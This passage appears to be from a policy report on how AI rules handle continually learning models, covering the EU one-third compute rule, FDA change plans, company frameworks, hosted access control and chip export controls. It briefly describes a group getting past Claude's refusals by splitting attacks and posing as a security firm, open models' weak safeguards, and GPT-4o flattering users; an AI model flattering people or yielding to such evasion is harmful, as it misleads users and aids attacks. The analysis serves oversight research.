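A separate part of the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the threshold for such a company to become a provider itself is one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers cross this threshold only "in exceptional circumstances". The law firm Freshfields describes the fraction as a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

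For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the line is at

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the model has 100 billion weights, the modifier would have to train it on about 5.6 trillion fragments of text to reach the threshold. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for a 10^25 run, this would cost about $4.6 million. A bank that fine-tunes the model on ten million fragments of its own documents uses 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and would have to do this about 550,000 times to reach the threshold.

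The rule is a weak test of danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned with fine-tuning that used far less than a third of any large model's compute. But the rule mainly determines who has to act as a provider. Without a high threshold, every small company that adapted a model would need to document a model it had not built. Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines.

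A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it must use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and kept the figure secret. The threshold based on the actual compute would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier without an estimate would have to use 3.3 × 10^22, which is fifty times lower. A customer whose modification used an amount of compute between these two thresholds could therefore become a provider only because the developer kept the figure secret.

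The one-third rule applies only to parties other than the original developer. Orrick explains that any further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, belongs to the life cycle of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A developer could double a model's training compute after release and legally still have the same model. The developer's duties continue throughout that life cycle, however, and the Code of Practice describes when to assess the most capable models again.

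### Updates to the safety report under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its chapter on safety and security requires a developer to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the developer considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

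- a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate, or much better ways of testing.

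If a deliberate change requires an update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Between full assessments, the Code provides for lighter tests at points the developer defines in advance, such as a certain date or amount of compute.

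These triggers suit learning systems better than the one-third rule because they depend on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into changing it. New tools and stored memories can set them off, just as new weights can. But much depends on how the word "materially" is interpreted, and the developer is the first to judge that. The six-month rule leaves less room for judgment but covers only a developer's best models.

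### Planned changes to American medical devices

The FDA has the longest experience with this problem. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, so a significant change generally requires a new submission. Software that improves with every batch of data would need repeated submissions. The agency proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission.

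The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test, and all must stay within the device's intended use. The second is a protocol that sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

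The guidance illustrates the limits of a plan with an imaginary intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping any increase in missed emergencies within a set margin. If the new version meets both targets, the maker can release it. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the new claim needs a new submission.

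If a maker departs from its plan, its device can become illegal to sell. To guard against gradual drift, the FDA also requires the risk assessment to compare each changed version with the unmodified device. A competitor seeking clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must also compare its product with the version from before any planned changes.

Few makers have used the option. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Use is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans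 in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It counted 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, including devices without AI. None of the public summaries for the radiology devices described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves. A plan should state how often each change will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital's copy adapts separately. The agency suggests "guardrails" that define the range of automatic updates. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff confirmed that continuously learning devices qualify and urged their makers to talk to the agency early.

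Apparently no authorized device yet learns in this way without a person approving each update. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) states that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorization, and that even changes within an authorized plan go through controlled validation. China's regulator does not permit adaptive learning in devices in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

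The update of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, is typical of how plans work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker retrained the locked model and tested it on patients whose data it had not used for training. To replace the previous version, the new one had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, and do no worse than the previous version in any of the patient subgroups examined. Under such a plan, the maker still trains, freezes and tests the model, but gets permission before it starts.

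In Europe, a learning medical device has to satisfy both the AI Act and the older Medical Devices Regulation. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two fit together for such devices, and Afdideh and colleagues find no European procedure equivalent to the FDA's plan. Article 43(4) provides the exemption but no process for getting a plan approved.

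### From multiples of compute to judgment in company frameworks

AI companies faced the same question when they wrote their safety frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed this way. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more arithmetic, so a model trained with the same FLOP by a method twice as efficient has twice the effective compute. The policy also required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of these techniques.

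Because the baseline was the last *assessed* model, small steps added up. If three models in a row each increased effective compute by a factor of 1.6, the third would have about 4.1 times the baseline (1.6^3) and would need the full assessment. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, instead called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, of May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

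Later versions replaced most of these numbers with descriptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers changes in how the company offers an existing model that make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, and incremental updates with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's version 3, of February 2026, relies more on a regular schedule. It provides for a risk report on the company's models as a group every three to six months, with additional analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

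The wording probably changed because multiples of compute had become hard to interpret once reasoning models gained ability from reinforcement learning and longer answers. The new wording can cover those gains. But an auditor with access to a company's records could have checked, at least roughly, whether effective compute had quadrupled. It would be much harder for the auditor to dispute the company's view that an improvement was not "meaningful".

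California has in effect made the companies' criteria part of its law. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. The statute leaves that phrase undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so writing precise criteria carries more legal risk than writing vague ones.

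### An assistant that learns every night

A hypothetical assistant has 100 billion weights and was originally trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. Every night, its developer trains the weights on a billion tokens from users' corrections, and every customer gets the new version in the morning. A short automatic test checks that nothing has broken, but no person approves the update. Each night's training takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.006% of the original compute.

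| Rule | When it requires a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| AI Act, assistant sold for a high-risk use, no limits set in advance | Possibly every night |
| AI Act, same use, limits set in advance | When the assistant goes outside the limits |
| One-third rule, original developer does the training | Never |
| One-third rule, another company does the training | Never if each night counts separately; after about 15 years if the nights add up |
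| Code of Practice | When the accumulated change becomes material; also every six months for the developer's most capable models |
| FDA, assistant sold as a medical device, no plan | Possibly every night |
| FDA, same device with an authorized plan | When an update falls outside the plan |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | After about 137 years by raw compute alone; every six months by the calendar |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | When the company judges the change large enough |

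If a system retrains every night, the rules on reassessment are unworkable unless the provider plans for the changes. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128 covers those that "may" affect it, and almost any retraining may alter accuracy for some group of people. A provider of recruitment software that retrains nightly would therefore face up to 365 conformity assessments a year. It would either stop the learning or set limits on it in advance. The exception in Article 43(4) is meant to allow the second option.

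The figure of 137 years probably overstates the wait under Anthropic's old policy. Raw compute would take 50,000 nights to grow by the required 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but effective compute also counts better methods, and the corrections might be unusually good training material. Even so, the fixed date would almost certainly trigger an assessment first. A fixed date is a crude trigger because it ignores how much the model has learned. But it suits a system that changes in very small steps, because it requires an assessment even if no single step is large enough to attract attention.

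Under the Code of Practice, it is unclear whether a nightly update counts as "deliberate", because the developer chose to train the assistant every night but did not choose what users would teach it. Suppose the accumulated change becomes material on the ninetieth night. If that update is deliberate, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing it. A three-week assessment would keep customers on the previous day's version, without 21 nights of corrections. If the update isn't deliberate, the developer can keep releasing new versions while it works on the report, which will then describe a model three weeks out of date.

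The table also depends on what people use the assistant for. As a general-purpose product, it isn't a high-risk system, so there is no conformity assessment to compare a later version with. CERRE discusses a company that gives such an assistant to all its employees, including HR staff who use it to summarize CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Nightly learning would make this harder to answer, because if recruiters keep correcting the summaries until they resemble rankings, the assistant may come to do high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE raises the same difficulty for agents whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to it.

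Finally, if the developer stored the corrections as notes and did not change the weights, neither the one-third rule nor a threshold set as a multiple of training compute would ever apply. The AI Act's test for high-risk systems, the FDA's rules and the Code of Practice could all still require an assessment, because they depend on how the system performs.

### Why a plan suits a narrow device better

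A plan made in advance works when its author can list what might change and measure it. Afdideh and colleagues tested an automated version of such a plan on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After each retraining, their software tested the new model on the same 4,067 patients. It rejected any model that detected fewer than 65% of cases and referred smaller declines to clinicians.

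The original model detected 72.3% of cases. When the researchers mixed unsuitable data from another hospital into the training set, detection fell to 70.2%. This was well above the minimum, but the software allowed each version to fall only 1.5 percentage points below the original, so it called for a clinical review. In a later round with badly corrupted data, detection fell to 42.8%, and the software rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the one in use. The researchers created most of these problems on purpose and chose illustrative limits, so the experiment shows that the decision rules work as designed, but not that they would catch every real failure. The software also measures drift only in the patients' data, not in how those data relate to the disease.

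This is possible for sepsis prediction because the model gives one kind of answer, hospitals later find out whether it was right, and a few numbers capture most of what matters. For a general assistant, nobody can list everything users will ask, and many answers have no agreed standard of correctness. User feedback isn't a reliable standard either, since users sometimes correct a right answer or reward one they merely like.

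More measurements don't solve the problem by themselves. Suppose a plan for the nightly assistant sets limits on 50 separate measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%,

or about 144 nights a year. A device with two measures would have a false alarm on about seven nights. The assistant's developer could loosen the limits until the alarms became rare, but it would then miss more of the small real changes that the plan is supposed to catch.

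The requirement to stay within an intended use is a deeper problem for general assistants. If the intensive care monitor gains an unexpected ability, its maker can treat that as an exception and go back to the regulator, but unexpected abilities are a large part of the reason to let a general assistant learn at all. A plan that covered only specific changes would forbid most of what customers are paying for, while a plan that permitted "improvement on users' tasks" would give a regulator nothing to check. This may be one reason the FDA doesn't appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, although in March 2026 it gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation.

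Developers of general systems could instead write a plan that lists what must not change. The nightly assistant might be allowed to learn anything as long as its scores on tests for hacking and biological weapons stayed below fixed levels and its refusals of dangerous requests did not weaken. Company frameworks already contain thresholds for such abilities, so a developer would mainly have to add frequent tests and a rule that stops the updates when a score crosses a threshold. The methods for measuring these changes are still immature, and such a plan protects only against the dangers it lists.

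A developer can also limit what the assistant learns from corrections. It might let corrections change only the assistant's tone, its knowledge of a customer's products and its handling of file formats, and make all other changes in releases that go through a full evaluation. This is easier when the assistant learns by storing notes, which software can check before saving, than when its weights change.

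## Controlling access through company servers and cloud providers

A developer can stop a bad update or limit what an assistant may learn only if it controls the computer the assistant runs on. Developers have that control over most leading models because they run them on their own servers and sell only the answers. Cloud providers, which rent out computers, are a second place where someone can check who is using powerful AI.

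### What a developer can do with a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer knows which account sent it. The developer can check both the request and the answer, before sending it, with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous subjects. Staff can also search logs for patterns across requests that seem harmless individually. They can suspend an account if they find misuse, or withdraw the model if it is at fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

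Monitoring can catch misuse that filters miss. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a hacking system around Claude Code and got past the model's refusals by splitting its attacks into small tasks and posing as a security firm. According to Anthropic's report on the campaign, the company detected the activity in September, spent about ten days tracing and closing accounts, and notified the victims. By then the group had tried to break into roughly 30 organizations and had succeeded with a few.

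Hosting also lets a developer offer an ability to only some customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. For biology, OpenAI announced in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that vetted life-science customers could apply for a less restricted version of the model.

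On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained the reasoning behind such steps the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That is largely true of a hosted model, but much less true of a model whose users can remove the safeguards.

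Some security experts think restricted access does more harm than good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Saxe also argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. Saxe would make the best hacking abilities widely available on company servers, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. This proposal drops the vetting but relies on hosting as much as Anthropic's does. The Claude Code case counts somewhat against Saxe's view of attackers, since a well-resourced group chose a monitored model, but it did so in 2025, when the open alternatives were weaker.

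### The American proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, recording details such as name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would also have to tell the department within 15 days.

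Ordinary export controls did not clearly apply, because a foreign company that rents time on a chip in an American data centre doesn't export the chip. The department relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. President Trump had used the act in January 2021 for Executive Order 13984, on identifying foreign cloud customers, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added the reports on AI training. Until the department set its own conditions, Biden's order counted a model as large if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a very large computing cluster.

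The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order on customer identification in force.

Congress has instead tried to amend the export law. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when foreigners use controlled chips over the internet, as it already can when someone ships the chips abroad. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The House passed another in January 2026.

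The reporting duty would have been easiest to apply to very large training runs, where it was least needed because a provider knows a customer of that size quite well without a rule. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A company that fine-tunes a 100-billion-weight model on ten million fragments of text needs about four chip-hours, which cost $8, and the proposal would not have required a report. A system that learns a little every day might never produce a reportable event.

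The duty to identify customers had no compute threshold, so training that needed less compute would have weakened it less. It would still have missed anyone using their own hardware. Goemans and colleagues note that critics have called know-your-customer checks for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules.

An identity check also gives the provider little information about what a customer does afterwards. If the cloud provider runs the model and the customer only sends requests, the provider can scan them automatically and keep logs only when a precise filter finds signs of misuse, such as pathogen development. If the customer rents bare machines and installs its own model, the provider may see only electricity use and data traffic. Goemans and colleagues think inspection would then require advances in confidential computing, which lets software process data that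 the machine's owner cannot read. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

### The lag of open-weight models

An attacker banned by one company can turn to an open-weight model, so the value of access control depends on how good those models are. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it.

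Open-weight models are now three to four months behind in general ability. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of December 3, 2026. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its index of many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

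Mozilla's figures also suggest that the gap is closing. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, which is a lead of 0.8 doublings. But the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would draw level after

*t* = 0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

Those rates probably won't hold, because developers of open models learn partly from closed ones and will have less to copy as they catch up.

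Researchers have studied hacking ability most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

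GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues describe it as having the kind of ability that Anthropic had restricted in April, which would make the head start about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeat that figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The gap may be wider for the most difficult attacks, so a lag in months is a better guide to routine ones. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found another open-weight model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models at turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

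All these figures compare public releases. If Anthropic holds back its next models, open-weight developers will appear to catch up even if the company's internal models are extending their lead. The public comparison is still the relevant one for people defending computer systems, except the few with early access.

The models differ more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but AISI also found very weak safeguards in recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers simply asked again.

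### From the frontier to one graphics card

Some models with published weights are so large that most people who want to use them have to rent machines or pay a company that runs them. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model underneath Cursor's Composer 2.5, has about a trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 top gaming graphics cards.

Smaller models later match the ability of larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model released in July 2025 scored 53 on a broad index of tests, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so small models may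 lag further behind in real work.

The data behind that estimate end in August 2025, and a forecast from 2026 implies a slower pace. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as able as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, so a closed model's hacking ability would take about two years to reach a single card. Together, the estimate and the forecast give a range of six months to two years. Regulators should probably plan for the shorter end for abilities that a small model can be specifically trained for.

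### What is left to check

An open-weight model can run on another company's servers or on the user's own machine, and the controls that remain in each case are very different.

| Control | Closed model on its maker's servers | Open-weight model on another company's servers | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying users | The maker | The hosting company | Nobody |
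| Filtering requests | The maker | The hosting company, if it chooses | Only the model's own refusals, which the user can remove |
| Watching for misuse | The maker | The hosting company, within its contracts | Nobody |
| Suspending a user | The maker | The hosting company, but the user can go elsewhere | Impossible |
| Withdrawing the model | The maker | Each hosting company separately | Impossible |

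*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion fragments of text a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A rule requiring large hosting companies to use filters and identity checks would cover much of the use of open-weight models, perhaps most of it. A determined attacker would avoid those companies, but many people who misuse models are neither skilled nor determined.

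A check at the point of download is much weaker because it has to succeed every time. When Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. The only reliable control at this stage is to stop the developer from publishing the weights. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated and rejected a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026. A ban would also remove the benefits of open weights, which according to AISI include private use with no data sent to the developer, low cost, models that no company can change or discontinue, and safety research that needs access to the weights.

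Hardware sellers could also identify their customers. This is practical for racks of data-centre chips, which few companies buy and export controls already cover. For gaming cards, sellers would have to keep records on millions of gamers, and those records would not cover the cards people already own.

An attacker with a private model usually has to use somebody else's service to do harm. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, whichever model designed the sequence, and websites can block suspicious accounts. These checks come late in an attack, but they don't depend on where the model runs.

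### Learned experience on the company's servers

Continual learning could strengthen a hosting company's control. Today, a user who loses an account can open another, or go to a competitor, and get an equally good model. But if the system has learned from months of the user's work, and the company keeps what it learned, a suspended user loses that as well as the account. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of the improvement came from stored transcripts, which a banned user would lose. Honest customers may also accept higher prices or worse terms because they can't take their assistant with them.

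The company could also examine what each copy has learned, stop a suspicious copy from learning more, or delete a harmful lesson if it is stored as a note. With a frozen model, the company has only a record of requests.

How much control this adds depends on the form the learning takes. If a company gives each of a million customers a full copy of a 100-billion-weight model, stored at four bits per weight, the copies take up 50 petabytes, and the company can't serve several customers from one set of weights in memory. If it instead gives each customer an adapter with a thousandth as many weights, stored at two bytes each, each adapter takes up 200 megabytes, and the million adapters together take up 200 terabytes. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep personal learning in small, separate files, which are easier to compare and delete.

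Small files are also easy to move elsewhere. Several coding agents already keep their notes in the user's project folder and send them to the company's servers only when a task requires them. A banned user could give the notes to an open-weight model and continue working, though a weaker model would produce worse results. An adapter is less portable because it works only with the model it was trained with, but if that model is open-weight, anyone can copy the adapter and use it.

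### Learned experience on the user's machine

If the user holds both the model and what it learns, the maker has less control than over a frozen open-weight model. Testers can at least examine a frozen model's published file and warn people about what it can do. Once a million copies have learned separately, testers can learn from the published file only what the copies were like before that learning.

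The lag then also becomes a less useful warning, because researchers measure it with models as released. A copy that has spent six months learning at a security company may be more capable than the version they tested, and its owner can share what it has learned as a small adapter, bypassing any check on downloads of the original. Learning could also help the closed companies, because they can collect experience from many millions of users, which a single machine cannot, so their central model may pull further ahead.

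Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how this affects responsibility. A developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and is the least able of the three to notice. If the agent's copy runs on the software company's servers, that company could test it periodically. If it runs on the agent's computer, probably nobody would test it until a customer complained.

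Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might respond by restricting how developers allow their models to change. A developer could, for instance, ship a local model that keeps notes but has no built-in means of changing its weights. That would do more to prevent accidents like the insurance agent's than to stop deliberate misuse, because a skilled user who has the weights can train them anyway.

### The privacy cost of watching each copy

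Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies of a model, and warns that this could raise privacy concerns. A learning assistant's record is more revealing than a chat log. It may combine years of information about a person's health, work and family, arranged for easy use. In a company, it may contain most of what the staff know.

Even accurate monitoring would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 20 out of a million users are planning an attack. A program that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand would produce a list of 19 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. Someone would then have to read the private records of everyone on the list, or close accounts without checking them.

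Goemans and colleagues propose combining signals, so that the company would look at raw logs only if a filter found dangerous content, the account also showed a spike in computation, and the activity didn't fit the known business of a verified customer. If only one in a hundred of the innocent users on the list also had such a spike, ten would remain. In practice, more would remain, because security researchers both discuss attacks and run long jobs. Verifying their identities would clear many of them, but they would have to give the company more personal information.

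A company could have software read the records first, so that its staff would never see most of them. The loss of privacy from such monitoring is acceptable for systems that can build a cyberattack unaided, but the risk from an assistant that drafts letters and remembers birthdays is far too small to justify it. A rule that required monitoring of every learning system would treat both the same. Heavy monitoring would also give privacy-minded customers a reason to move to local models, which are not monitored.

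### Whether the strongest systems will stay hosted

The best argument that access control has a future is that inference is becoming more important. If the most impressive results come from thousands of agents reasoning for days, someone with a copy of the weights and one graphics card can't reproduce them. They have to use a company's data centre, and the company can ask who they are and what they are doing.

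The argument holds for work at scale but not for a single attack. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million fragments of text for one attempt at its simulated network. A home graphics card that processed 1,000 fragments a second, counting both reading and writing, would take about 28 hours to process that many. A thousand such attempts would take it more than three years. Rented machines would take far less time. AISI estimates that one attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, so a thousand would cost roughly $1,200.

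Some serious attacks need little computing power. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 worth of computing, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a web page.

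An attacker's computing also might not stand out in a cloud provider's records. A full attempt at AISI's network uses one part in 400,000 of what Fireworks processes in a day. Goemans and colleagues are therefore unsure whether misuse will need an amount of inference unusual enough for a provider to notice.

Longer reasoning also helps weaker models catch up, so an attacker who can pay for the extra computation has less need of a closed model. The strongest systems will therefore probably remain available only through hosted services, while each of their abilities becomes available elsewhere within months and on home computers some time later.

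Rule-makers can therefore use hosting to gain time. The vetted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months, by Anthropic's estimate, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in that time. The benefit depended on how many of those flaws were fixed before GLM-5.3 came out.

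## Chip export controls and the need for computing power

American export controls on chips are also meant to gain time, in this case over China. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that developers use to train and run large models.

Supporters of the controls argue that the most capable models need vast amounts of computation, which is affordable only with advanced chips because older ones use far more electricity and cost far more for the same work. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and three firms outside China make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies them with data. They conclude that the United States and its allies can refuse to sell to China, and that China will need years to build a substitute.

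The value of delaying China through export controls also depends on how quickly AI improves. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as central to the current debate. If that process is close, a lead of a few months could become very large, but if progress stays gradual, China gets each ability somewhat later and the controls achieve much less.

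### From the 2022 rules to the rule of November 2026

The first rules required a licence to export the best chips to China, which the Commerce Department would refuse by default. Because the rules defined those chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other, Nvidia made versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, including the H800. The department restricted these versions too in October 2023, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

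In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an advanced chip though no longer its best, to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The department has since approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary. Approval didn't guarantee delivery, because Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China, according to Parekh's newsletter issue *AI* (2026).

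Two days later a new rule took effect. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export agency, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

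"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for such comparisons, has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for a 10^25 run, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and under five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1.

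The rule therefore has its own compute threshold, measured in operations per second instead of total operations, and efficiency gains weaken it in the same way. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a site just under the limit could do in about four months next year what takes it a year today.

### China's chips and data centres

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older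 910B. A 910C does about 76% as much work as an Nvidia H100.

The result is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 (about 3% of Colossus 2) to 141,000 (still only about 12%).

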